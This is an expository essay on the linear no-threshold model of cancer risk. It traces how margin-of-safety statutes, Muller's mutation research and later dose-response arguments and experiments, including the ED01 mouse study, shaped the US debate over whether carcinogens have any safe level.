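# No-Threshold Models of Cancer Risk and the Search for a Statutory Safe Level

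## What did the law mean by a safe level?

The linear no-threshold model assumes that the added cancer risk from radiation or a cancer-causing chemical is proportional to the dose, however small. Half the dose carries half the added risk, and only a dose of zero adds none. Regulators use the model to estimate risks too small to observe directly.

During the 1970s the US Congress passed several statutes that required regulators to hold pollutants to a level protecting public health with a margin of safety. A margin of safety makes most sense if some level of exposure harms nobody. If every exposure above zero carries some risk, as the no-threshold model assumes, then somebody has to decide how much risk a "safe" limit may allow. American agencies eventually began to state that acceptable risk in numbers.

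### Dose, response and lifetime risk

A dose is the amount of a substance that reaches the body. Toxicologists usually express it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. For air pollution, the concentration in the air people breathe generally serves as a proxy for dose. A response is the effect of the dose. Some responses, such as narrowing of the airways, vary in severity. With cancer, a higher dose mostly changes the share of exposed people, or exposed rats, that develop tumours.

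A threshold is a dose below which an agent causes no harm. Thresholds can differ from person to person, so the threshold for a whole population may be far below that of most of its members. The linear no-threshold model assumes that carcinogens, which are agents that cause cancer, have no threshold. Scientists carried this assumption over largely from research on radiation and genetic damage.

Cancer risks are expressed as lifetime figures. An added lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 means that if 10,000 people were exposed for their whole lives, one more of them would be expected to get cancer than otherwise. In a city of a million people with that exposure, this would mean 100 extra cases over a 70-year lifetime, or about three every two years. At a risk of 1 in a million, the same city would expect one extra case in 70 years. Both numbers are small compared with the number of people who would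 die of cancer anyway. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) attributes roughly one in four American deaths to cancer, which would be about 250,000 of the city's million people.

Extra cancer cases are estimated through a risk assessment rather than counted. Rosenthal and colleagues divide this calculation into four parts: deciding whether the agent causes cancer, working out how the response varies with dose, estimating how much of the agent people take in, and combining these into a statement of risk. A legislature could write a numerical risk limit into law. Their example is a rule that dioxin in freshwater fish must fall until the average sport fisherman's added lifetime cancer risk is below one in a million. But most American environmental statutes are older than risk assessment as a profession, and Congress set their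 standards in words rather than numerical risk limits.

### Dividing by a hundred

Toxicologists already associated the words "safe level" with a method. To set a limit for a chemical in food, they fed groups of animals different daily doses and looked for the highest dose at which they saw no harm. They then divided that dose by a safety factor, usually 100, to get the "acceptable daily intake" for people.

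Suppose rats given 200 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day develop liver damage and rats given 50 do not. The toxicologist divides 50 by a safety factor of 100 to get 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, and so calls 35 milligrams a day safe for an adult weighing 70 kilograms.

Dourson and Stara (1983) cite Lehman and Fitzhugh (1954) as one source for the factor of 100. Dourson and Stara find that justifications for the factor differ somewhat but generally rest on two kinds of variation, each of which can be given a factor of ten. In the example, the first factor of ten lowers the dose from 50 to 5, in case people are more sensitive than rats. The second lowers it from 5 to 0.5, in case some people are more sensitive than others.

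The factors of ten are conventions. *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation* (Thompson, 1979) reproduces an exchange from a 1976 hearing on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals. A toxicity expert named Nisbet explained the two factors of ten and said that he had used their product, 100, for PCBs in 1972. By 1976 he thought it too small. He said that one of the tens should be at least 20 and that further factors were probably needed, though he did not know how large. Radiation limits had a similar history. Thompson quotes the writer William Lowrance's remark that "the factor one-eleventh is never chosen", which refers to a 1956 recommendation by two expert bodies that the public receive at most a tenth of the dose permitted to workers.

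If a threshold exists, even an arbitrary factor can produce a safe dose, because the toxicologist needs to know only that the threshold is somewhere above the final figure. Without a threshold, the same division greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Suppose that the "no-effect" dose really gave 1 animal in 100 a tumour, an effect that a test on fifty animals would miss more often than not. If people respond as the animals do, and risk is proportional to dose, dividing that dose by 100 leaves an added risk of 1 in 10,000.

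### The margin of safety in the Clean Air Act

The phrase "margin of safety" came to environmental law from engineering. Thompson finds its earliest surviving use in federal legislation in a 1969 mine safety act, which required hoists to have cables strong enough for a full load with "a proper margin of safety". Engineers can test cables until they break, measure how much their quality varies, and choose a margin to cover that variation.

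John Middleton proposed the idea for air pollution the following year. He was commissioner of the National Air Pollution Control Administration, the federal body whose work soon passed to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). At a Senate hearing, Edmund Muskie, the Maine Democrat who led the drafting of the Senate's clean air bill, asked him whether a national standard could be set at a "no-effects" level. Middleton replied, in testimony Thompson quotes, that identifying such a level was "very likely not possible". He suggested setting the standard below the lowest level at which studies had observed an effect, with a margin of safety. One reason he gave was that nobody knew whether a given pollutant was worse in Arizona's dry air than in Maryland's humid air. He called the size of the margin "always debatable" and said some people wanted a level ten times lower than the lowest at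 which an effect had been observed.

Middleton's method resembled the toxicologists' routine of taking a dose from the studies and then moving down from it to allow for ignorance. His version was looser, because he started from the lowest dose that did harm, while the toxicologists started from the highest dose that did none, and he had no customary number to divide by.

The Senate committee adopted his reasoning. In its report, it called margins of safety essential for protection against "hazards which research has not yet identified". It also wanted the standards to protect sensitive people, such as asthmatics and people with emphysema, as judged from a representative sample of the sensitive group. *2007 Critical Review* (Bachmann, 2007), a history of American air quality standards, reports that the Manufacturing Chemists Association asked Congress to replace "health of persons" with "public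 health" so that regulators would not have to protect the single most sensitive individual in the country. The final statute uses the association's wording.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 describe the margin of safety in two ways. Section 109 covers widespread pollutants such as carbon monoxide and sulphur oxides. It directs the EPA's Administrator to set limits on their concentration in outdoor air that are "requisite to protect the public health" while "allowing an adequate margin of safety" (statutory text on OpenJurist). Section 112 covers hazardous air pollutants, which can cause death or serious illness. It directs the Administrator to limit what each kind of factory or other source may emit, with an "ample" margin of safety.

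*The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (Graham 1985) traces the phrase "ample margin of safety" to a compromise in Congress. The House bill had no separate section on hazardous pollutants. The Senate bill would have banned their emission unless the EPA could show that a departure from the ban was not hazardous to health. The senators expected the list of pollutants to be short, and named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium as candidates. The Nixon administration asked the negotiators from the two chambers to delete the section. They kept it but replaced the explicit ban with an instruction that the Administrator choose the level that "in his judgment" gave an ample margin of safety. They did not expressly allow him to consider cost. Muskie told the Senate that the result could still force a plant to close if it had no way to control its emissions, and that a standard might allow no measurable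 emissions.

Congress used the phrase "margin of safety" again in the 1972 water pollution amendments, the Noise Control Act of the same year and the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974. It did not specify how large the margin should be in any of these laws.

### Did Congress believe in a threshold?

Branagan takes the 1970 standards to rest on the assumption that pollution below a threshold does no harm, and calls that assumption probably false. Bachmann disagrees about what Congress assumed. He points out that the word "threshold" appears in neither the statute nor its legislative history, and that nothing in either shows Congress thought a margin of safety required a threshold.

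Muskie's statements support both readings. In the Congressional Record (1970) for 21 September, he promised Americans air "that will have no adverse effects on their health". Later in the same speech, explaining the section on hazardous substances, he said the committee had seen strong evidence that "any level of emissions of certain pollutants" might do intolerable harm. The Senate passed the bill the next day, 73 to 0. After the vote, Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (1970) a Louisville newspaper article that described the coming standards simply as limiting pollutants to amounts safe for health.

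He was blunter in 1977, when he told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record (1977), that "there is no threshold health effect". Witnesses had been telling his committee this for fourteen years. Absolute protection would require zero emissions, which he thought impossible in places with dirty air. He had a reason to stress the point, since he was arguing for extra protection of regions whose air was still clean. A speech from 1977 is also weak evidence of what senators believed in 1970. His remark about hazardous pollutants is better evidence because he made it while presenting the bill.

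So Bachmann seems to be right about belief. Congress adopted the toxicologists' method without committing itself to the assumption that makes the level it produces harmless. Some EPA officials still found the threshold approach quite workable. In Lathrop and Finklea's *Air Pollutants—Safe Concentrations?* (1974), John Finklea, a physician who directed one of the agency's research centres, preferred it to two alternatives, weighing costs against benefits and cutting emissions to zero or as close as feasible. He granted that in theory any amount of a pollutant might hurt somebody susceptible, but said there was little practical information to support the idea. However, he was discussing car exhaust and ordinary air standards, where breathing and heart problems were more of a concern than cancer.

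Even for such pollutants, the threshold was less helpful than it seemed. Thompson describes how the EPA asked health experts for the probability that ozone at 0.12 parts per million, the standard it adopted in 1979, would lower people's resistance to bacterial infection. One expert put it below half of one percent, another above 50 percent and a third above 80 percent. A regulator who is sure that a threshold exists but has only such guesses about where it lies must still choose how much risk to accept.

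### The law that did not look for a safe dose

Congress had once taken a different course in the Delaney Clause, part of the Food Additives Amendment of 1958 and named after the New York congressman James Delaney. The amendment lets a manufacturer use an additive once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe for its intended use, and the usual way to set a safe dose was to divide a no-effect dose by 100. The clause, however, forbids the FDA to find an additive safe if it causes cancer when people or animals eat it, or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in either.

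Neither the dose people would eat nor the additive's usefulness matters under the clause. Rosenthal and colleagues call it a "bright line of zero risk", a bright line being a definite level of risk fixed by statute. The clause therefore works the same way whether or not carcinogens have thresholds. It applies to substances that manufacturers add on purpose and can leave out. Asbestos, by contrast, was already in the walls of older buildings when the EPA came to regulate it, and demolishing them released fibres into the air.

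### The argument in steps

Put together, the margin-of-safety laws and the linear no-threshold model produce a short argument:

1. A safe exposure is a harmless one.
2. A carcinogen has no harmless dose above zero.
3. Zero exposure is often unattainable.
4. So regulators must often accept some risk of cancer, and decide how much.

The third step is the least controversial, although "unattainable" can cover anything from physically impossible to very expensive. The first two are both disputed.

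People commonly call a bridge or an airline safe while knowing that it carries some small chance of disaster, which counts against reading "safe" as "risk-free". Judges later read the Clean Air Act in much the same way. If "safe" means "acceptably risky", a carcinogen can have a safe level even without a threshold, but the word does not help the regulator find that level.

The second step is a claim about biology, and the EPA was careful with it from the start. Graham reports that in its first asbestos rule the agency supposed that some levels of exposure carried no detectable risk, but said that "these levels are not known". For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, it wrote that there "may be" no concentration entirely without risk. A threshold may exist even if no one has found it, though a regulator lacks a number in either case. Some carcinogens may have a threshold, if they cause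 tumours only through an injury that small doses do not inflict.

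## Why were carcinogens assumed to have no threshold?

The assumption began with experiments on fruit flies, in which the American geneticist Hermann Muller found in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, or lasting changes in genes. Muller (1946) described how he counted them in his Nobel lecture, *The Production of Mutations*. He bred flies with visible marker genes on their chromosomes, so that a cross should produce two recognisable groups of offspring. If one group was missing, the chromosome its members would have inherited had acquired a lethal mutation. In the treated germ cells, which give rise to offspring, half an hour of X-rays produced over a hundred times as many mutations as would have arisen naturally in a whole generation.

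Muller's collaborators then found that the number of mutations was proportional to the dose, however quickly the flies received it. Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri, an Indian student working under Muller in Edinburgh, ran the most extreme test. Carlson (2011) reports in *Why Is a Nobel Laureate Being Slandered as a Liar?* that 400 roentgens (an old unit of radiation exposure) caused the same percentage of mutations over 28 days as in 30 minutes. If cells could repair damage when given enough time, the slower dose should have caused fewer mutations. Muller told his Stockholm audience that such findings left "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose". He thought that each mutation came from a single "hit" close to a gene.

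This went further than the evidence. Four hundred roentgens is enough to kill roughly half the people who receive it at once. Ray-Chaudhuri had shown that weak radiation did as much damage per roentgen as intense radiation, but not that one roentgen did a four-hundredth of the damage that 400 did.

Muller was also talking about inheritance. He mentioned only in passing in his lecture that radiation might "perhaps" start cancers by altering genes in ordinary body cells. He had been bolder in 1937, when he wrote that it was "but a logical step" to regard cancers arising after irradiation as mutations (quoted in Caron, 2003, *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*).

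### Fallout and leukaemia

The question became political after the United States began testing hydrogen bombs in 1952, spreading radioactive dust around the world. In 1954 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, said that the radiation was far below any harmful level. Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), objected in a speech that June. According to Caron, he said there was "almost certainly no threshold value" for mutations, though he allowed that the gains from testing might be worth the risk.

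In June 1956 the National Academy of Sciences (1956) announced the results of a year-long study and warned that radiation from any source was harmful to life. Its genetics panel, which included Muller and Sturtevant, recommended that regulators treat mutations as proportional to dose. The panel was concerned about harm to later generations. Caron finds that the Academy's reports and a British counterpart from the same year hardly dealt with cancer.

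Edward Lewis, another Caltech geneticist, made the connection in *Science* in May 1957. He compared leukaemia rates in four groups: survivors of the atomic bombs, patients treated with X-rays for a spinal disease, children irradiated for an enlarged thymus, and radiologists. Leukaemia was a good cancer to study because radiation seemed to cause so much of it. A 1950 study had found that American radiologists died of it at ten times the rate of other doctors.

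According to Caron, Lewis reasoned that leukaemia rose in proportion to the accumulated dose of radiation, as he would expect if a mutation in a body cell caused it. Geneticists had found no threshold for mutations down to about 25 roentgens, so leukaemia probably had none either. Caron calls this the first serious challenge to the belief that radiation causes cancer only above a threshold.

The human data were sparse, and other scientists interpreted them differently from Lewis. Brues (1958), in *Critique of the Linear Theory of Carcinogenesis*, concluded that they did not show a linear relation. He granted that they were too sparse to rule one out, but thought a threshold or some other curve more probable. Much of Lewis's case therefore depended on the analogy with mutations.

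### From radiation to chemicals

Radiation experts adopted the linear model without claiming to have proved it. *Response to Calabrese and Selby "Mistakes discovered"*, by Little, Ainsbury and colleagues, quotes the 1965 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow. The commission did not know whether a threshold existed and saw "no practical alternative" to assuming that risk was proportional to dose. It said the assumption might be wrong but was unlikely to understate the risk. A committee of the National Academy recommended linear extrapolation again in 1972, after two scientists had told the Senate that emissions from nuclear power plants would cause many cancers.

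Genetics offered a precedent for extending the no-threshold assumption from radiation to chemicals. During the Second World War, Charlotte Auerbach and J. M. Robson in Edinburgh found that mustard gas could produce as many mutations as a heavy dose of X-rays. If radiation caused cancer by altering genes, chemicals that altered genes might also cause cancer, with the risk likewise proportional to the dose.

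The EPA adopted this approach for chemicals in its interim cancer guidelines of 1976. Its earlier "cancer principles", short statements of policy on carcinogens, had alarmed scientists, companies and members of Congress. According to Anderson, the critics feared that the agency would treat every chemical that caused cancer in animals as equally potent and try to push exposure to all of them towards zero. With a straight-line model, regulators could instead distinguish a strong carcinogen, which has a steep line, from a weak one, and estimate the risk that would remain at a given exposure. This made it easier to permit some exposure, although the model is usually thought of as strict.

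Overy and Richardson (1995) describe in *Regulation of Radiological and Chemical Carcinogens* how the EPA came to make the same assumption about radiation and most chemical carcinogens. The EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) are more selective, calling for a linear approach when scientists know too little about how an agent causes tumours, or when the evidence suggests that risk is linear at low doses. The case for linearity is based on three theoretical arguments.

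### One mutation in one cell

Suppose that a single mutation in a single cell can start a cancer. A tissue contains N cells, and a dose d gives each of them an independent chance of bd/N of suffering that mutation. The constant b represents the potency of the agent. Each cell escapes with probability 1 − bd/N, so all of them escape with probability (1 − bd/N)^N. With billions of cells, this is practically the same as exp(−bd). The probability P that at least one cell mutates, and so that the person gets cancer, is

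P = 1 − exp(−bd)

Toxicologists call this the one-hit model. Expanding the exponential gives

P = bd − (bd)²/2 + …

In the one-hit model, the cancer risk from a dose d is P = 1 − e^(−bd), where b is a constant. When bd is small, its square is much smaller, so P is almost exactly bd, a straight line through zero. If b = 0.1, a dose of 10 gives a 63 percent risk. A dose of 0.1 gives 0.995 percent, and a tenth of that dose gives 0.09995 percent, almost a tenth of the risk. The curve bends at high doses because a person who already has cancer cannot get it again from a second hit.

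There is good evidence that a cancer grows from one cell. In *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) cite evidence from women who inherit two forms of a particular enzyme, one on each X chromosome. Their normal tissue contains some cells with one form and some with the other, but each of their tumours contains only one form, as one would expect if all the cells in a tumour descend from a single cell.

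However, a cancer that starts in one cell may need several mutations. If it needs two, and only the chemical can cause them, the risk at low doses is proportional to the square of the dose. Cutting the dose to a hundredth then cuts the risk to a ten-thousandth. The risk still has no threshold, but a straight line drawn down from a high dose would greatly exaggerate it at low doses. The one-hit argument therefore cannot justify linearity for cancers in general.

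### Adding to a process already under way

Crump and colleagues gave an argument against a threshold that holds even when a cancer needs many steps. People already get cancer from other chemicals, radiation and accidents inside their cells. If a new agent speeds up one of the processes behind those cancers, even its first molecule adds to a total that is already causing harm.

Let D₀ be the combined effective dose of everything already driving the process, and let H(D) be the rate of cancer that a total effective dose D produces. A dose d of the new agent raises the total to D₀ + cd, where c converts the new agent into the same units as the rest. If H is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

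H(D₀ + cd) = H(D₀) + cd × H′(D₀) + smaller terms

H(D₀) is the cancer rate without the new agent, and H′(D₀) is the slope of the curve at the existing background. The smaller terms shrink faster than d, so at low doses the added cancer is close to cd × H′(D₀), which is proportional to d. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, and the background moves the relevant piece away from zero dose, where the curve might be flat.

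The two-mutation case shows how much difference a background dose can make. Suppose that the risk of cancer at dose D is H(D) = 0.05D² and that the background is 2 units. Then 20 percent of people get cancer without any added dose, about the same share as among Americans when Crump and colleagues were writing. Adding 0.01 units raises the figure to 20.2005 percent, and adding 0.02 units raises it to 20.402 percent, so doubling the added dose almost exactly doubles the added risk. If the same agent acted on its own, 0.01 units would cause cancer in only 0.0005 percent of people, about 1/400 of the risk it adds to the background.

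The result requires that the agent contribute to a process that already causes cancer, rather than cause cancer by a separate route. The doses need not add together exactly as the formula assumes, but the curve must be smooth and already rising at the background dose. If the process has a threshold and the background dose is below it, the slope there is zero, and a small enough addition does no harm. Crump and colleagues had in mind agents that permanently alter cells. They were less sure about agents that act indirectly, for example by changing gut bacteria.

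The evidence that carcinogens and background causes produce cancer by a shared process was plausible but not decisive. Doctors generally cannot tell a cancer caused by a chemical from one that would have arisen anyway, but similar tumours can have different origins. Muller's experiments on flies give some support from genetics. He found that the gene mutations caused by radiation were of the same kind as natural ones "in every respect which has been investigated", and he had calculated that natural radiation was much too weak to cause most natural mutations. So radiation seems to add to mutations that were happening for other reasons.

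Regulators can also use the multi-step models that Crump and colleagues studied to judge how much a straight line might overstate the added risk of cancer at low doses. If an experimental dose doubles the background rate of cancer, a line from that point down to the background rate overstates the added risk at low doses by at most 44 percent. If the dose adds a hundred times the background rate, the line can overstate it about 22-fold. Vinyl chloride might have been such a case, since it causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, though Crump and colleagues noted recent evidence that it also causes common tumours.

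They found the practical consequences "bleak". If a chemical makes up 10 percent of the diet in an excellent animal test and causes no detectable cancer, the added risk must be under about 1 percent. To guarantee a risk below 1 in 100 million, a target that others had proposed, a regulator using the straight line would have to cut the dose by a factor of a million, to 100 parts per billion. Most food additives are useless at that level. A carcinogen detected in animals would therefore usually have to come off the market. They added that this gave companies a reason to make their tests as bad as possible.

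### Thresholds that differ between people

Even if every person has a threshold for a chemical, any increase in a city's exposure may harm someone. Suppose that a million people have thresholds spread evenly between 50 and 150 units, with 10,000 people in each one-unit range. If they each already take in 60 units from other sources, 100,000 of them are past their thresholds. One more unit each would harm another 10,000 people, two units would harm 20,000, and half a unit would harm 5,000.

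This also depends on background exposure. If people took in only 40 units from other sources, everyone in the city could take in another 10 without harm. Variation between people makes a population's threshold lower and less distinct, but removes it only if some people are already at their own threshold. Variation also doesn't guarantee a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. If sensitive people become rarer very quickly at lower doses, and there is no background exposure, the risk falls much faster than the dose. Crump and colleagues point out that an earlier method of estimating safe doses, by the statistician Nathan Mantel and the cancer biologist W. R. Bryan, can be interpreted this way. They also apply the argument to cells, since one person has an enormous number of cells that may each have a different threshold.

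The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, applied the no-threshold idea to diseases other than cancer in *Science and Decisions* (2009). Its committee concluded that variation between people and existing disease could make a population's response linear at low doses even where individuals have thresholds. It recommended a common approach to cancer and other illnesses, instead of the usual assumption that everything except cancer has a threshold. If the committee was right, it is also hard to call any level of exposure to many ordinary pollutants "safe".

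### Repair, adaptation and hormesis

The best-known objection is that cells repair their DNA. Repair reduces the risk, but it creates a threshold only if cells repair every added injury up to some dose. If they repair 99 of every 100 injuries whatever the dose, the risk is a hundredth of what it would have been, but it is still proportional to dose. If repair works somewhat better at low doses, the risk there is less than proportional but still above zero.

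Little and colleagues cite a United Nations review that found mutations increasing linearly with radiation dose down to at least 50 milligrays, roughly the dose from a few CT scans, and described an overall threshold for cancer as unlikely. Mutations are counted after cells have had a chance to repair themselves, so the finding is evidence against perfect repair at that dose, but it doesn't settle whether repair is perfect at smaller doses.

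Another objection is based on adaptive responses. In some experiments, cells that receive a small dose of radiation suffer less damage from a large dose soon afterwards, apparently because the small dose has activated their defences. These experiments show that cells react differently to small and large doses. But the small dose may still have done some harm, even if it protected the cells against the later one, and lifelong exposure to a pollutant differs from two doses in an experiment.

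Hormesis is the stronger hypothesis that a small dose of something harmful is beneficial. As the dose increases, the rate of harm first falls below the background rate and then rises above it. Hormesis would undermine the additivity argument, because Crump and colleagues assume that a higher dose never lowers the rate of cancer. If hormesis occurs, a regulator who cut exposure too far might cause cancers.

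The main advocate of hormesis is Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts. In *Regulation of Carcinogens*, he says he searched for nearly two years for a study validating the old threshold model at low doses, and found none. He and his colleagues then compared the threshold, linear and hormetic models on several datasets and report that only the hormetic model predicted low-dose responses well. But some of these data came from screening anti-tumour drugs and from testing antibacterial compounds on *E. coli*. A small dose of poison can make bacteria grow faster, but that is very different from a small dose of a carcinogen preventing tumours in people. Carlson also complains that Calabrese gives no molecular explanation for hormesis comparable to the one geneticists have for mutation.

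Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016), in *Epidemiology Without Biology*, argue that radiation researchers have neglected adaptive responses and hormesis. Some official bodies have also doubted the linear model. Ulsh (2012), in *The New Radiobiology*, notes that in 2005 the National Research Council judged the evidence on low doses of radiation consistent with the model, while the French academies of science and medicine concluded the opposite. Hormesis has serious defenders, but neither the cell experiments nor the bacterial data establish it for human cancer.

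### The charge of misconduct

Calabrese also claims that the linear model won acceptance through dishonesty. His case against Muller concerns fruit fly experiments that the geneticist Curt Stern supervised for the wartime Manhattan Project. In one, Warren Spencer gave flies X-rays over a few minutes and found mutations in proportion to dose. In another, Ernst Caspari exposed flies to gamma rays over about three weeks and found no clear increase in mutations. Calabrese takes this result as evidence of a threshold. Stern first attributed this result to an unusually high number of mutations in the unexposed flies, but Caspari found earlier studies with similar numbers. Stern then had the paper include a statement that nobody could accept a threshold until someone had explained why the two experiments disagreed. Calabrese counts at least 25 differences between the experiments, and no one has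 ever determined how these affected the results.

Stern sent Muller the draft shortly before the Nobel ceremony. According to Calabrese, Muller replied on 12 November 1946 that the findings were a serious challenge and should be repeated quickly, and that he could not fault Caspari as an investigator. In his Nobel lecture a month later, Muller said there was "no escape" from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose. Calabrese calls this deceptive in *Muller's Nobel Prize Lecture*.

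Carlson, who studied under Muller, gives a different account. He says that Muller put off considering the manuscript until he returned from Sweden, and that Stern then published it without claiming a threshold. He also rejects the idea that fear of fallout motivated Muller, because fallout became an issue only with the hydrogen bomb tests of 1952.

If Calabrese reports the November letter accurately, Muller knew of a contrary result and should have mentioned it in his lecture. "No escape" was too strong anyway, because his lowest dose was 400 roentgens. But in the letter he also asked for the surprising experiment to be repeated, as a scientist who doubted the result would. He could have believed everything he said in the lecture, and overconfidence explains what he said at least as well as deceit does.

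Calabrese objects that Ray-Chaudhuri controlled the temperature poorly in his experiment, changed the strain of fly midway and pooled the results. Raman and Jha (2026), in *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, answer that he repeated the experiment eight times with consistent results and described its limitations in his paper. The consistent results are a reasonable answer to the objection to pooling, but they would not reveal a fault common to all eight repeats.

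Calabrese (2017) makes a graver accusation against the 1956 panel in *LNTgate*, alleging "deliberate falsification and fabrication of the research record" in the service of an ideology. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, James Crow, who served on the panel, recalled that the main disagreement was over whether to measure the harm from mutations by their effect on people's ability to survive and reproduce. Some members thought this was a misleading measure of human welfare. His recollection does not refute the charge of falsification, but it suggests that members argued openly about how to estimate the harm and were not divided over thresholds.

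Most of the people in this dispute have a stake in it. Carlson was defending his teacher, and he points out that Calabrese has received money from the nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had a bomb programme to protect in the 1950s. It kept Muller from speaking at a 1955 conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, saying that his paper mentioned Hiroshima.

Many radiation scientists think the dispute has little bearing on present limits. Beyea (2016), in *The linear no-threshold theory*, says that data on fruit flies stopped mattering in the 1960s, when results from mice became available, and that the model now depends on studies of large groups of exposed people. Little and colleagues likewise trace its use in radiation protection to the international commission's work in the 1960s and to human data, with prudence as a further reason. These accounts explain the model's present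 use better than its history, because Lewis relied on the geneticists' belief that mutations have no threshold, and his argument helped bring that belief into cancer research.

Even if Muller misled his audience in Stockholm, the additivity argument does not depend on his fly experiments or Caspari's. To refute it for a particular chemical, a critic has to show that the chemical causes cancer by a separate route, that the background is still below a threshold, or that small doses do more good than harm.

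## Can a study show whether a threshold exists?

The direct way to look for a threshold is to give animals smaller and smaller doses of a carcinogen until it causes no extra tumours. But some animals get cancer without the carcinogen, and their number varies by chance from one group to the next, so at low enough doses researchers cannot tell a few extra tumours from none.

Suppose 10 percent of untreated rats develop tumours, and a small dose raises this to 10.1 percent, an added risk of 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 rats in each group, an experimenter would expect 100 tumours among the untreated rats and 101 among the treated ones. Chance commonly moves each count up or down by nine or ten, so the treated rats would have fewer tumours than the untreated ones nearly half the time.

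### The number of animals

A larger experiment reduces the influence of chance. To find out how large it must be, the experimenter first chooses two error rates. A common choice is to accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the dose is harmless, and to want an 80 percent chance of detecting the added risk if it is real. If p₀ is the share of untreated animals that get tumours and p₁ the share of treated ones, the number n needed in each group is approximately

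n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 and the 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. With p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.101,

n = 6.18 × 0.1808 / 0.001² ≈ 1.1 million

The number of animals needed is inversely proportional to the square of the added risk, so detecting a risk ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many animals. Detecting an added risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 110 million animals in each group, and detecting 1 in a million takes about 1.1 trillion. An ordinary cancer test has 50 animals per group, so the experimenter could reliably detect an increase from a cancer rate of 10 percent only if the rate rose to about 29 percent or more.

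Rare tumours are easier to study, because even a few of them stand out. But suppose that untreated animals never get a certain tumour and that none of 1,000 treated animals gets it either. The true risk could still be 3 in 1,000, because at that risk a group of 1,000 would have no cases about 5 percent of the time. To rule out a risk above 1 in a million with the same confidence, a study would need three million treated animals with no cases.

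Experiments can lower the upper limit on where a threshold might be, because any threshold must be below every dose shown to cause cancer. A dose that produces no observed increase in cancer may be below a threshold, or it may carry a risk too small for the experiment to detect.

### Weinberg's trans-science

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the response was linear, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setters then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg reported that confirming this directly would take eight billion mice at 95 percent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 percent.

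Alvin Weinberg called a question "trans-scientific" if it is a question of fact that scientists can state in their own terms but cannot answer. One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers calculated it at about 1 in 10 million per reactor per year by combining the failure rates of components, but they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. To check the figure directly, they would have had to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

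A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair. No finite experiment can prove that a dose is completely harmless, as Weinberg pointed out, but whether a study can determine the shape of the curve at a particular low dose depends partly on money and method. Weinberg also allowed for indirect evidence, such as experiments comparing X-rays with more densely ionising radiation. These pointed to a quadratic response to X-rays at low doses, though he considered them only suggestive.

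He thought scientists should first settle what they could, and that hearings with opposing sides were the best way to deal with the rest. In a later essay, published by the National Academies Press, he observed that the law expected the regulator to act even when the question was trans-scientific.

### Twenty-four thousand mice

In the 1970s the National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR), a US federal laboratory, tried to get closer to the low doses by feeding female mice 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF), a chemical known to damage DNA. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) describes 81 treatment groups, totalling 24,192 mice, whose food contained either no 2-AAF or between 30 and 150 parts per million (ppm). Some groups ate 2-AAF throughout the experiment and others for only part of it. The investigators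 wanted to estimate precisely the "effective dose" that gives an extra 1 percent of animals a tumour, not to find a threshold, so the experiment is known as ED01.

The Carcinogenic Potency Database, a compilation of animal cancer tests, lists these results for mice that ate 2-AAF for 24 months:

| 2-AAF in food (ppm) | Mice with liver tumours | Mice with bladder tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 383 (2.3%) | 1 of 384 (0.3%) |
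| 30 | 55 of 900 (6.1%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |
| 35 | 55 of 639 (8.6%) | 2 of 638 (0.3%) |
| 45 | 57 of 445 (12.8%) | 1 of 445 (0.2%) |
| 60 | 71 of 415 (17.1%) | 3 of 415 (0.7%) |
| 75 | 62 of 311 (19.9%) | 3 of 311 (1.0%) |
| 100 | 47 of 160 (29.4%) | 25 of 160 (15.6%) |
| 150 | 56 of 130 (43.1%) | 100 of 130 (76.9%) |

Liver tumours increase almost in a straight line with dose, although a line between the top and bottom rows would give a rate of 10.5 percent at 30 ppm, and the actual rate was 6.1 percent. Bladder tumours hardly increase up to 75 ppm and then increase very steeply. A straight line between the same rows would give about 140 mice with bladder tumours at 30 ppm, but there were none.

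The linear model is badly wrong for bladder tumours over this range of doses. That doesn't establish a threshold, because a group of 900 mice could easily have no tumours if the true risk were 1 in 500. Idahosa-Taylor cites a calculation by Purchase and Auton that, for a change in bladder tumours as small as the observed one to be statistically significant, the lowest-dose group would have needed 27,000 mice, more than the whole experiment used.

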